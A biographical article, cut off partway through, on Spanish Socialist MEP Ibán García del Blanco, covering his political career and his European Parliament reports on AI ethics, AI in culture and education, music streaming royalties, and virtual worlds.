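# Ibán García del Blanco: Spanish Socialist politician and Member of the European Parliament, 2019–2024

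## Law, local politics and the Socialist Party's culture portfolio, up to 2019

Ibán García del Blanco, born in León on 8 February 1977, is a Spanish politician who sat in the European Parliament for the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE) from July 2019 to July 2024. He is best known there for the report behind Parliament's October 2020 request for binding ethical rules on artificial intelligence. Before joining the European Parliament, he served in local government and the Spanish Senate, and held the culture portfolio in the PSOE's national leadership.

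### León and the Senate

García del Blanco has a law degree from the University of León. It is unclear whether he ever practised; all his known posts before 2019 were political or public.

His earliest office was a seat on León city council. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and public office-holders, dates it from 2003 to 2011. Those years come from Wikidata, which volunteers edit, so they are plausible but not certain. They match Spain's municipal elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011, which would give him two full terms, starting at the age of 26. He was also a provincial deputy, a member of the council that supports the smaller municipalities of León province. The province's municipal councillors choose the deputies from among themselves, so he must have held that post while he was a councillor.

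He next moved to the Senate in Madrid, again without a direct vote. Most Spanish senators are elected at a general election, in which each mainland province returns four. The regional parliaments appoint the rest. Under Article 69.5 of the Constitution, each region appoints one senator, plus another for every million inhabitants, and must divide these seats among the parties in proportion to their strength in its parliament. Castile and León, with about two and a half million people, appointed three senators, while its nine provinces elected 36. Both kinds of senator have the same vote in the chamber.

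Politicians sometimes move from one route to the other. María del Mar Angulo Martínez held one of the region's appointed seats until she won an elected one for the province of Soria in December 2015. The regional parliament then designated Ignacio Cosidó to fill the vacancy, according to a notice from that parliament, the Cortes de Castilla y León (2016).

The appointed seats follow party strength, so a party that loses a senator mid-term can in practice expect to name the replacement. García del Blanco's seat had belonged to Óscar López, whom the regional parliament had designated in July 2011 on the Socialist group's proposal. López resigned on 20 February 2012, according to the Cortes de Castilla y León's *Designación de Senadores* (2012). Eight days later the full chamber designated García del Blanco in his place, and the Cortes published the decision in a companion notice, also titled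 *Designación de Senadores* (2012).

He held the seat for about two and a half years before it returned to López, the man he had replaced. The Cortes de Castilla y León's *Designación de Senadores* (2014) records that the chamber designated López again on 10 September 2014, after García del Blanco resigned. The notice does not give the exact date of his resignation.

Party politics probably explains the exchange. López left the Senate in February 2012, shortly after becoming the PSOE's organisation secretary, the official who manages the party's internal affairs. He returned to the Senate a few weeks after Pedro Sánchez won the party leadership and brought in a new team in July 2014. García del Blanco may have joined the national leadership then, and by November 2015 he was in charge of culture there.

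### The 2015 culture programme

That month, he presented the PSOE's culture programme for the general election on 20 December. Its main promises were a separate culture ministry, a State Council of Culture, lower value-added tax (VAT), a new intellectual property law against piracy, and a statute for artists. In Spain, a statute for artists means a set of tax, social security and employment rules suited to people who work irregularly and may earn most of a year's income in a few weeks.

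Two of the promises would have reversed decisions by Mariano Rajoy's conservative government, which had put culture in the same ministry as education and sport in 2011 and raised VAT on cinema, theatre and concert tickets from 8% to 21% in 2012. The PSOE lost the 2015 election and could not enact its promises until June 2018, when Sánchez became prime minister through a vote of no confidence.

The ministry came first, although it covered both culture and sport. Its first minister, Màxim Huerta, resigned within a week. On 13 June, on Sánchez's proposal, the king appointed José Guirao, a former director of the Reina Sofía museum, through the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 418/2018* (2018). Guirao had spoken at the 2015 event, so people around the programme reached office even where its proposals were not adopted. Culture has since become a separate ministry, and sport is now under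 the education ministry, as shown in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez presents the National Plan for Cultural Action Abroad 2026-2028* (2026), a page from the prime minister's office.

VAT is a more awkward case because the PSOE's opponents did much of the cutting. Rajoy's government lowered the rate on live performances to 10% in 2017. The rate on cinema tickets fell to the same level in July 2018, a month after Sánchez took office, but under a budget Rajoy's ministers had drafted.

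In March 2019 the Spanish parliament passed a law that tightened the administrative procedure against websites offering works without permission. The law also brought two European directives into Spanish law, but it only amended the existing intellectual property act and so fell short of the new act proposed in the 2015 programme. The artists' statute was introduced in stages. A decree-law of December 2018 contained a first group of tax and social security measures, and the government reformed the employment rules for performers and technical staff in 2022. There is no clear record of the State Council of Culture.

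García del Blanco had left the Senate in 2014 and had no vote on any of these laws, and several had support well beyond his party, so it would be a stretch to call them his. The programme is better evidence of what he was working on. Piracy and the artists' statute both concern how people who make creative work get paid, an issue he took up again in his copyright work in the European Parliament.

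### Acción Cultural Española

He became president of Acción Cultural Española (AC/E), the state-owned company that promotes Spanish culture at home and abroad, after the new government offered him the post in June 2018. In his foreword to the company's annual report, *Memoria Anual 2018*, he described the offer and called AC/E the figurehead of Spain's cultural diplomacy.

AC/E is a company, not a department of the culture ministry. In 2018 its board included representatives of public bodies under both the culture and foreign ministries, and in 2026 La Moncloa lists it under the Ministry of Finance. It organises exhibitions and concerts, marks historical anniversaries, and runs the Spanish presence at world expos and at art and architecture biennials. One travel grant scheme helps Spanish artists and professionals work abroad, and another brings foreign programmers and other influential visitors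 to see work at festivals and fairs in Spain. Both cover the performing and visual arts, film, literature and music. Artists can also apply for residencies in other countries.

In 2018, for the fortieth anniversary of the Spanish Constitution, the company helped to exhibit works from the Reina Sofía in both houses of parliament, with a companion exhibition at the museum. Its other activities that year included an exhibition about Cervantes that toured Spanish and Cuban cities, and a long programme in Colombia that placed Spanish artists and cultural managers in the country's main festivals and markets.

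García del Blanco inherited most of this, because he received the offer halfway through the year and the Colombian programme had begun in January. He singled out the Spanish pavilion for the world expo in Dubai as a project for his own period. During 2018 the company settled the terms of participation and designed the building and its contents.

His foreword is a better guide to his priorities. He wrote that AC/E was working to keep up with new digital trends and make people aware of the need to respect intellectual property rights. He also mentioned rural depopulation, cooperation with schools and support for people starting cultural projects. In a passage on Latin America, he listed the preparations for the 500th anniversaries of Havana and Panama and for a congress on the Spanish language in Córdoba, Argentina. He argued that Spain should do more in the region because its ties there set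 it apart from other European countries. He kept up that interest later. ESNS's *Ibán García Del Blanco*, a speaker biography from a Dutch music festival and conference, lists the Euro-Latin American Parliamentary Assembly among his duties as a member of the European Parliament.

AC/E did have a real digital programme. Its board had made studies of the digital transition in culture one of the aims for 2018, and the company published a yearbook on digital culture. It also backed an educational video game with the national ballet, an online platform about theatre, and a multimedia book on the ancient town of Numantia, built around a virtual plan that specialists made from a photographic survey of the site.

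These projects are about using technology to make and spread culture, and the yearbook was older than his presidency. Apart from the concern with intellectual property, they hardly deal with regulation. He did not mention artificial intelligence in the foreword. AC/E put him in regular contact with digital questions, particularly copyright, a year before he went to Brussels, but little here suggests that he was already moving towards AI law.

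### The 2019 election and how members work on a file

Spain voted for the European Parliament on 26 May 2019, and García del Blanco stood sixth on the PSOE's list. The country is a single constituency in these elections and the lists are closed, so voters choose a party and cannot reorder its candidates. The PSOE won 20 of Spain's 54 seats, so sixth place was safe. As with the Senate, the party's decision mattered most for him. He took his seat on 2 July.

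In the European Parliament, which he then entered, committees do most of the detailed work. One committee takes charge of each file, which may be a proposed law or a report on some subject. It appoints a **rapporteur**, the member who drafts the committee's report and negotiates its text. Each of the other political groups can name a **shadow rapporteur** to follow the file and negotiate for the group. A **group coordinator** leads one group's work within a committee, which includes bargaining with the other coordinators over who gets which file. Another committee with an interest in the subject can send the committee in charge an **opinion**, which is non-binding advice.

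Parliament can amend and reject most European laws, but with few exceptions only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose them. Parliament can use a **legislative initiative report** to formally ask the Commission to propose a law, often attaching a draft of the text it wants. A majority of all members, not just those present, must vote for the request. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons.

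García del Blanco's report on AI ethics was of this last kind. He wrote it as rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee. According to ESNS, he was also coordinator on that committee for the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the PSOE's group in the European Parliament.

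## Entering the European Parliament and writing the 2020 report on AI ethics

### Committee work

García del Blanco was a full member of the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) from July 2019 until the term ended in July 2024, and one of its vice-chairs until January 2022. The committee deals with civil and company law, intellectual property and members' immunity. His background was closer to the work of the Culture Committee (CULT), but he was only a substitute there. Substitutes can speak, table amendments and write reports, but they vote only in place of an absent full member. He also served on the Petitions Committee, which handles requests and complaints from the public. His other roles were on the inquiry into governments' use of Pegasus and similar spyware, and on the delegations for Parliament's relations with Latin America.

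Tiemo Wölken, a German member, was the S&D Group's coordinator in Legal Affairs when the committee voted on García del Blanco's AI ethics report in October 2020, according to the group's press statement that day, *With binding standards on ethics, we can make AI safer*. The ESNS biography that lists García del Blanco as coordinator mentions events of March 2022, so it describes a later period.

### How the file reached him

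Parliament's committees had trouble dividing up the work on AI in early 2020. By May, about a dozen reports were under way and talks on a special AI committee had almost stalled, according to *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*, the Brussels news agency Agence Europe's account of a Legal Affairs Committee debate on 12 May.

The Legal Affairs Committee had a good claim to the ethics file because it had prepared the February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, in which Parliament formally requested legislation. In 2020 the committee took on the ethics report, companion reports on liability and intellectual property, and a fourth report on AI and international law. Parliament announced the referral of the international law report on 16 January, according to its record of the procedure. The ethics report has the preceding file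 number, so the committee probably received both at about the same time, a month before the Commission published its white paper on AI.

It is unclear why García del Blanco received the ethics file. As a vice-chair with a law degree, he was an ordinary choice, but he had no known record on AI.

### The spring 2020 draft

His draft combined a resolution setting out Parliament's views with the full text of a regulation for the Commission to propose. He chose a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state, whereas a directive needs national laws to take effect.

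The first paragraph of the draft, reproduced in Statewatch's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework*, called for AI to respect human oversight and "allow the retrieval of human control at any time". García del Blanco also proposed a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence and a European certificate of ethical compliance, according to *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*, a news item in the European criminal law journal eucrim. The agency would set common criteria for national bodies to use when checking high-risk systems. The 2017 resolution had already asked the Commission to consider such an agency.

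Most of the duties in the draft applied to AI systems at every level of risk. National supervisors would classify a system as high-risk if they found it likely to breach the regulation's ethical principles, and the draft had no list of sectors or uses to guide that decision.

Facial recognition was a delicate subject because the Commission had not yet taken a position on it. García del Blanco decided against a ban. Agence Europe reported that his draft required public authorities using remote recognition to respond to a national emergency to limit the purpose and duration of its use.

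He then tabled 16 amendments to his own draft and 11 to the Culture Committee's opinion on it, as listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO related to 2020/2012(INL)*, a page from an independent database of Parliament's work. He wanted operators to be able to trigger a "fail-safe shutdown" and called for minimum cybersecurity standards in proportion to the risk. The committee kept both ideas in its text, along with his request, in an amendment to the culture opinion, that AI systems reflect the Union's cultural diversity and many languages. Another of his culture amendments called for clearer intellectual property rules on works made with AI, a subject the committee left to the companion report.

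### The amendments and the lost agency

Parltrack counts 1,489 amendments to the file across all the committees involved. Some of the most far-reaching came from Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member of the liberal Renew Europe group, and appear in Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*. They probably represented his group's position, since Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists Renew's Séjourné as a shadow rapporteur and attributes the same opening amendment to him.

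Vázquez Lázara wanted the regulation to apply only to high-risk AI. A system would count as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely and its particular use also made such risks likely. The Commission would keep an exhaustive list and review it every six months if necessary. He also proposed a right to redress, and guidelines to make national supervisors assess systems in the same way.

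Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and rapporteur on liability, sought similar changes. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* shows that he too inserted "high-risk" into the draft and wanted to leave businesses "enough leeway" to develop new technology.

García del Blanco had to take these demands seriously because only five of the 24 members who voted in committee belonged to his group, while the EPP and Renew together had ten.

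The proposed agency met the widest resistance. In the May debate, the EPP, Renew and two groups further to the right all questioned it. García del Blanco offered to revise the proposal, but not merely to save money. He told colleagues that Parliament should give up the agency only if it had no added value. Vázquez Lázara suggested giving the work instead to an existing body, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, its data protection supervisor or its ombudsman.

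In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the committee left coordination to the Commission or any EU body that might later be given the task, and named the same three bodies as examples. García del Blanco still favoured a European agency. His explanatory statement in the same document mentions one, and on the day of the committee vote he called an agency the best way to guarantee coordination.

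Other parts of the draft changed as well:

- **Scope.** Most duties now applied only to high-risk AI, although a short article on legality, dignity, autonomy and safety still covered every system.
- **Human control.** The resolution called for people to be able to regain control of high-risk systems "when needed", instead of "at any time".
- **High risk.** The test now depended on likely harm, with a list of sectors and uses.
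- **Facial recognition.** The permitted purpose grew from national emergencies to "substantial public interest", but authorities also had to disclose the use and limit it to particular places.

The changes to scope and the high-risk test were the largest concessions. They turned a general code for AI into a law mainly about selected uses, with a few principles for the rest.

### The votes

The committee approved the compromise amendments on 28 September and the whole report on 1 October, by 20 votes to 0 with 4 abstentions. It adopted the two companion reports the same day, according to the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*. Members of the EPP, S&D, Renew, the Greens and the conservative ECR group voted for the ethics report, as did one member without a group. Three members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group and one from the Left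 abstained.

Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). It needed 353 votes from the 705 members. The earlier concessions partly explain the broad support, and a request to the Commission was also easier to back than a law that would bind companies.

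### What the proposed regulation required

The regulation that the committee sent to plenary covered AI, robotics and related technologies, including their software, algorithms and data. It applied if anyone developed, deployed or used any part of the technology in the EU, even if the data or software was elsewhere.

A technology was high-risk if it carried a significant risk of harming people or society in breach of fundamental rights or safety rules. The assessor had to consider the sector, the specific use and how severe the harm could be. Severity depended on the extent of the harm, the number of people affected, the total damage and the effect on society. Harm included financial loss, loss of privacy and the loss of a job or educational opportunity.

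An annex listed eight sectors, including employment, education, healthcare, transport and defence. It also listed 14 uses, including recruitment, student grading, lending, automated driving and autonomous military systems. The list was "cumulative", meaning a technology had to match both a sector and a use. Some entries fitted this rule badly. Political campaigns, for example, were a listed use, but a party's campaign software does not clearly belong to any of the eight sectors.

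The duties fell on developers, who control how a technology is built; deployers, who manage its operation and benefit from it; and users, who use it for purposes other than development or deployment. Each was responsible to the extent of their involvement. High-risk systems had to be secure, reliable, accurate and explainable, with a fallback plan and a way to disable unsafe functions. Those responsible had to document the system, be able to prove that it complied, and respect workers' rights and intellectual property. Supervisory authorities would assess its environmental impact.

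The regulation prohibited discrimination on grounds such as race, gender, disability, age, religion and political views. Different treatment was lawful only if it served a legitimate aim, was proportionate and necessary, and had no less harmful alternative. The definition of bias referred to a "prejudiced personal or social perception", which is hard to test in software, although a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) pointed to poorer results for particular people or groups.

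Under the resolution's proposals, only public authorities could use biometric data to identify people remotely in public areas, and courts could review the criteria and limits for such use.

Each member state would appoint an independent supervisor to decide which technologies were high-risk, check that they complied and monitor them afterwards. Petitjean, in *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*, highlighted the demand for an external, impartial assessment in advance. A developer's own assessment could inform the supervisor's decision but could not replace it. If a high-risk system passed, the supervisor would have to issue a European certificate of ethical compliance. Companies with lower-risk products could apply for one voluntarily, and the resolution suggested making the certificate a condition for public contracts involving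 high-risk AI.

Enforcement was the weakest part. The articles set no fines and did not expressly bar uncertified systems from the market. They left member states to take "all measures necessary", so penalties could have differed between countries, despite the aim of common rules.

### A hiring system as an example

Suppose an employer in Madrid buys software from an American company to rank job applications. The regulation applies because the employer uses the software in the EU. Employment is a listed sector and recruitment is a listed use, and a poor ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The Spanish supervisor would therefore have strong grounds to classify the system as high-risk.

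The American company is the developer. It must design the software to be secure and explainable, consider how customers might misuse it, and keep records that the supervisor can audit. The employer is probably a deployer, since it manages the system and benefits from it. Its staff must be able to overrule the ranking or stop the software.

If the software has learned from past hiring decisions to rank women lower, it breaches the rule against discrimination. The employer could still favour applicants with a licence the job genuinely requires, even if more men than women hold one. The supervisor would check the system against all these duties and issue the certificate if it passed.

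A rejected applicant who suspected discrimination could seek redress for the harm or go to the supervisory authority, which would have to carry out a compliance assessment. But the applicant might not know that software had ranked the application. The article on disclosure mentioned developers, deployers and users, and an applicant is not clearly any of these. The resolution called for written notice to applicants and an explanation of how to request human review, but the articles did not spell out either duty.

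Software that scores existing employees is a harder case because it belongs to the employment sector, but recruitment was the only listed use specific to that sector. The resolution recognised that employers could use AI to monitor and evaluate workers, but the high-risk duties would probably not have applied to a private company's monitoring software until the Commission updated the list.

### The economic case and the objections

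The European Parliamentary Research Service estimated in September 2020 that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP, about 2% of the EU's annual output at the time, and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. These gains depended on the EU acting together before a competing global model emerged, and on strong oversight and enforcement. The estimate concerned a common framework in general and came out before the committee settled its text, so it is weak evidence for the specific duties and checks that members adopted.

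García del Blanco argued on economic grounds that separate national laws could break up the single market, while common standards would build trust in European AI. The first claim is stronger, because a company selling in several countries would clearly benefit from following one set of rules. It was much less certain that customers would choose European AI because it met stricter ethical standards.

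He also argued against letting the industry regulate itself. His explanatory statement begins with an exchange from the film *Blade Runner*, in which the bounty hunter Deckard says that if machines are a benefit, they are not his problem. García del Blanco argued that public authorities could not take that attitude. He said they had to prepare for harm as well as encourage useful technology, and pursue aims beyond profit, such as preventing discrimination.

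To address the concern about over-regulation, the committee asked the Commission to close only existing legal gaps, use existing tools where possible and limit the burden on small companies. It also asked for an impact assessment before any further legislative steps. Its most substantial response was to restrict most duties to high-risk AI. A small company with a high-risk product would still have needed an outside assessment, however, and the committee did not estimate the cost.

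### AI, war and international law

The ethics report also had a long section on defence. Much of it came from the Foreign Affairs Committee's opinion, written by the Estonian member Urmas Paet, and several paragraphs are almost identical. The section called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons that could strike without meaningful human control. It also called for people to be able to deactivate military AI that went beyond its mission, and for a "black box" to record the system's data transactions.

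Gilles Lebreton, a French member of Identity and Democracy, was preparing the parallel report on AI and international law, which covered military uses and the exercise of state authority. He approached weapons differently, arguing in his working paper that the major military powers were unlikely to accept a treaty banning such weapons, so Parliament would have more influence by proposing ways to regulate how they were used.

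García del Blanco tabled 51 amendments to Lebreton's draft, according to Parltrack's *51 Amendments of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO related to 2020/2013(INI)*. One of the first replaced Lebreton's opening statement about AI's effect on people's lives with a passage about its effect on societies and their "basic social and economic principles and values". The new passage came almost word for word from his own ethics draft. The next amendment introduced the idea of a common framework, which was central to his report. The committee voted on Lebreton's report on 10 December 2020, and Parliament adopted it on 20 January 2021.

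## Work on culture, copyright and virtual worlds, 2020–2024

While he was working on AI ethics, García del Blanco also took on a report on AI in education, culture and the audiovisual sector, which was closer to his old culture portfolio. Sabine Verheyen, a German member of the EPP, wrote it for the Culture Committee. According to Parltrack's record of the procedure, García del Blanco was the S&D Group's shadow rapporteur for both the report and the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on it, so he could press the same points in both committees.

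### AI in schools and the arts

He signed 70 amendments across the two committees, as listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO related to 2020/2017(INI)*. Many reused terms from his ethics report, and in one he asked the Commission for a regulation on ethical principles for AI. The amendments on teaching were more specific. He wanted all AI in education to count as high-risk and teachers to supervise any system that dealt with pupils. AI was not to make final decisions affecting a student's opportunities, such as a final mark, without full human supervision. He also opposed replacing in-person teaching with AI, especially for young children.

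The committee accepted much of this, in places almost word for word, in the European Parliament's *REPORT on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021). But the report was inconsistent on his main point. An opening recital and an early paragraph classed education as high-risk, while a later paragraph only asked the Commission to assess whether it was.

His version also went further than his ethics resolution, under which a system had to match both a listed sector and a listed use to count as high-risk. If everything in education were high-risk, school timetabling software would face the same strict rules as software that marks exams.

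He defended the idea in plenary on 18 May 2021. In a speech printed in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), he argued that education was a clear case and that technology should never replace the relationship between students and teachers. He also thought AI could change culture so much that the sector deserved a second, more specific look. Parliament adopted the resolution the next day by 623 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions.

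In his amendments on culture, he asked the Commission to review intellectual property law in light of AI while respecting authors and performers. He also wanted legal consequences for people who maliciously make or spread deepfakes. The final text included both ideas. Eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, members also wanted clear conditions for feeding copyrighted images, music and films into AI systems.

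They were less sure about the output of those systems. They stressed that a work's originality depends on its author's personality, but suggested considering protection for AI-generated art to encourage "this form of creativity". Later that year, García del Blanco was also shadow rapporteur on a report about the Commission's intellectual property plans, according to Parltrack's *9 Shadow reports of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO*.

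### How streaming pays songwriters

In 2023 he was the Culture Committee's rapporteur on authors (composers and songwriters) in the European music streaming market. These authors own rights in the song itself, while a label or performer usually owns the rights in a particular recording.

A streaming service typically keeps about 30% of its subscription and advertising income. Around 55% goes to the owners of the recordings, who pay performers under their contracts. The remaining 15% or so goes to songwriters and their publishers, often through a collecting society, which licenses the works of many authors together.

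Most services divide the money pro rata, by each track's share of all plays. Suppose a service has two subscribers who pay €10 each, and it passes on €14 of the €20. One subscriber plays ten tracks, all by a local band, and the other plays 90 by a star. The band's music earns a tenth of the pool, or €1.40, of which about 30 cents goes to its songwriters and publishers. Under a "user-centric" model, the service divides each subscriber's money among the tracks that person plays. The band's music then earns €7, of which €1.50 goes to its songwriters and publishers.

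All songwriters and publishers together receive €3 in both cases. A new formula can therefore help less popular music, but only higher royalty rates or higher prices can fix a songwriting share that is too small overall.

The European Parliament's *Cultural diversity and the conditions for authors* (2024) noted that streaming brought in 67% of the music sector's global revenue, yet most authors earned very little from it. MEPs complained that subscription prices had not risen since the services began, despite inflation and far larger catalogues, and that major labels and the most popular artists took much of the money. They also blamed fraud, such as bots that inflate play counts.

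Poor data adds to the problem because a collecting society has to match each recording to the song behind it. If the songwriter's name is missing or wrong, the payment may arrive late or go to someone else. Parliament wanted accurate credits attached from the moment a work is created, using the industry's international identification codes.

### Royalties and recommendation algorithms

Parliament called for "pre-digital royalty rates" to be revised but did not propose a figure. It asked the Commission to examine contracts, market concentration and other ways of dividing revenue, and to consider policy proposals if voluntary efforts failed. Members also condemned "payola" schemes, in which authors accept less money, or none, in return for more visibility.

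Recommendation algorithms affect income because they help decide which tracks people hear. Services did not have to explain how these systems worked or to promote European music. Parliament asked the Commission to propose transparency rules to prevent fraud and unfair practices. It also wanted measures, including a legal framework, to keep European works visible in playlists and recommendations, with indicators for the range of genres, languages and independent authors. The Commission had already launched a study of how easily listeners could find European music, and Parliament wanted the measures to build on its results.

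Members asked the Commission only to "reflect on the possibility" of quotas. García del Blanco's June 2023 draft had already treated quotas as something to consider, according to *Music streaming*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. He had asked outright for a legal framework, but the final text made it depend on the study.

### AI-generated music

García del Blanco tabled about 30 amendments to his own draft in September 2023, several of them on generative AI. The most ambitious, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO related to 2023/2054(INI)*, would have let authors, performers and other rights holders "easily authorise or prevent" the use of their works to train AI, and would have given them fair pay whenever they agreed.

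The adopted text was weaker. It supported authors' right to "reserve and license" their works for AI training beyond scientific research, but left out the explicit demand for fair pay. The word "reserve" refers to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. García del Blanco's wording suggested that companies should ask first, which would have given authors a stronger position in negotiations.

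He had more success with transparency. Parliament agreed that AI providers should publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data, wherever the training took place. The AI Act contains a similar duty, and the Commission issued a template for the summaries in July 2025. In December 2025 it opened a consultation on which technical opt-out methods AI companies should recognise.

Parliament also wanted listeners to know when a track was "mainly" AI-generated, but the clear label it wanted would cover only music made purely by AI, without an author's personality or creativity. A producer who made a song with AI and then rewrote a verse could probably avoid the label. Members also asked for better tools to detect deepfakes that copy a singer's voice, and an easy way for artists to report them.

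### The vote and the response

Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 January 2024 by 532 votes to 61, with 33 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. Unlike the ethics report, it was not a formal request for a law.

In a statement quoted by The Independent, García del Blanco said that crediting authors and paying them fairly had "always been our priority". That fits the culture programme he presented in 2015.

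GESAC, which represents Europe's authors' societies, congratulated García del Blanco in *European Parliament adopts its Report on the Music Streaming Market* (2024) and urged the Commission to propose legislation. The Irish society IMRO, one of its partners, disclosed in *Music streaming report adopted in EP plenary* that the two had worked to get specific priorities into the report. Their praise is therefore better evidence of successful lobbying than of the report's quality. The independent labels' association IMPALA (2024) also welcomed the report and considered its own reform plan to have the same goals.

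There is no clear record of how the streaming services responded to the vote, but some were already changing their payments. Deezer had agreed a model with Universal Music that gave more weight to artists with a regular audience. Spotify was about to stop paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year. Both changes concerned recording royalties, so neither raised the songwriters' share.

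*Parliament votes in favor of report on streaming law* (2024), from the German news service Table.Media, was more critical. It argued that members had won their broad majority by asking mainly for studies instead of making concrete demands. The Commission also had no time to propose a law before the European elections that June. The criticism is fair on royalties and quotas, but less fair on algorithms, where Parliament clearly asked for legislation.

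### Avatars, tokens and virtual worlds

On the same day, Parliament adopted a second report by García del Blanco, on the legal questions that virtual worlds raise. He wrote it for the Legal Affairs Committee with Axel Voss, the EPP member who had tried to narrow his ethics draft. In the European Parliament's *Policy implications of the development of virtual worlds* (2024), members welcomed the Commission's definition of virtual worlds as lasting, immersive environments that blend the physical and the digital in real time. They listed the many EU laws that already applied, including the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products. García del Blanco had drafted the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on that law.

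An avatar, the figure that represents a user, has no legal personality, so the person or company using it is responsible if it is used to harass somebody or sell counterfeit goods. Finding them is difficult, particularly if they act through a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs on software rules and members' votes and may have no registered company to sue.

Parliament therefore wanted the people behind avatars to be identifiable, but it also wanted users to be able to stay anonymous wherever the law did not require identification and anonymity was technically reasonable. A platform can do both by knowing who its users are and hiding their names from one another, but members did not say this. They had good reason to worry about privacy, since the data from a virtual reality headset can identify a person as reliably as a fingerprint. They also left open whether avatars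 might one day need their own legal status.

Jurisdiction was a harder issue. Someone whose reputation suffers online can sue in each country where part of the harm occurs, which makes little sense if the harm occurs everywhere. The EU's Court of Justice also lets victims sue in the country where they have their main interests. Parliament suggested considering whether to add that rule to the Brussels I Regulation, the EU law on which courts hear cross-border disputes.

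Suppose a woman in Seville buys a plot of virtual land from another collector. The plot is sold as a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique entry on a blockchain, which an American company issued. She has probably bought only a licence to use the plot, though she may believe she owns it as property. If a French artist designed the building on it, she cannot sell posters of the design, because the token does not include the copyright. Parliament wanted authors to receive a payment each time someone resells a token based on their work.

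Then the company blocks access to the plot. Because her contract is with the collector, she does not count as the company's "consumer" under the Brussels I Regulation and may have to sue in the United States. If she had bought the plot directly from the company as a consumer, she could generally have sued in Spain. Parliament asked the Commission to review such cases and propose amendments where necessary, while guarding against parties shopping around for a favourable court.

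Members noted that copyright might not protect works AI generates by itself, because originality depends on a human author. Existing law still covers work that people create with AI's help. Members did not repeat the 2021 resolution's suggestion of protecting AI-generated art to encourage more of it. They asked the Commission to extend its discussions with interested groups to generative AI.

Voss concluded after the committee vote that existing rules were "absolutely appropriate", according to IEU Monitoring, while García del Blanco spoke of the challenges ahead. In the resolution, members asked mainly for guidelines and regular checks of current law, but doubted that traditional rules on jurisdiction would still work.

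Parliament adopted the text on virtual worlds by 491 votes to 106, with 35 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. The majority was smaller than for streaming. Some members doubted that there was much to regulate. Emmanuel Maurel, a French member of the Left group, wanted the text to call virtual worlds a failure so far. His amendment, in Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2023/2062(INI)*, cited a virtual event that the Commission held in November 2022, which cost an estimated €387,000 and drew six people. The final text acknowledged only that few people had taken up the technology, and cited experts who thought it might need another 10 to 15 years to reach its full potential. With so few users, it made more sense to ask for guidelines and periodic reviews than for a new law.

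## The AI Act, and his work since leaving Parliament

### The special committee on AI

In June 2020, Parliament voted to create the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), a plan that had seemed close to failing in May. The committee had 33 members and worked from September 2020 to March 2022. According to ESNS, García del Blanco was the S&D Group's coordinator there as well.

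AIDA had no power to amend or draft laws. Its members heard experts on subjects such as health, jobs, defence and competition with the United States and China, and then advised on what the EU should do. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, chaired it. Axel Voss of the EPP wrote the final report, in which he stressed competitiveness and warned that Europe was falling behind globally in technology. Parliament adopted the report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

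García del Blanco spoke in that debate, according to Parltrack's *71 Plenary speeches of Ibán GARCÍA DEL BLANCO*. Only six of the 71 speeches have artificial intelligence in the title, and the others range from Venezuela to energy prices. AI therefore took up a small part of his time in the chamber, though the list doesn't cover his committee work.

In April 2021, just before the Commission proposed the AI Act, he told Euronews that AI "must always have a human-centered perspective" and had to respect fundamental rights. Euronews paraphrased him as contrasting this with countries like China, which had used the technology for mass surveillance.

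García del Blanco called for human-centred AI, as most politicians in Brussels did by then. More distinctively, he wanted the benefits of AI to be "as social and as distributed as possible". He returned to this idea in 2023, but the AI Act deals with safety and rights and has no rules for sharing the economic gains.

AIDA probably made the later negotiations easier. In the June 2023 debate on the Act, printed in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), Tudorache said the committee had left members better prepared than ever. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, also credited Parliament's preparation for its compromise on 3,300 amendments. Tudorache had chaired the committee, but his claim is plausible because many members had already spent 18 months on the subject.

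### His part in the Act

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Parliament's Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees led the work on it jointly, with Tudorache and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D Group, as rapporteurs. García del Blanco had a less central role as the S&D shadow rapporteur for the opinions of the Legal Affairs and Culture committees, which Voss and the Czech member Marcel Kolaja wrote. He signed 260 amendments.

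Parliament's rules can give a committee that writes an opinion exclusive competence over part of a file. The committees in charge must then accept its amendments to that part without a vote. The Legal Affairs Committee had this power over four articles, according to Estrella Durá, another Spanish Socialist member:

- **Article 13** required developers of high-risk AI to explain how a system works and where it may fail.
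- **Article 14** required that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it.
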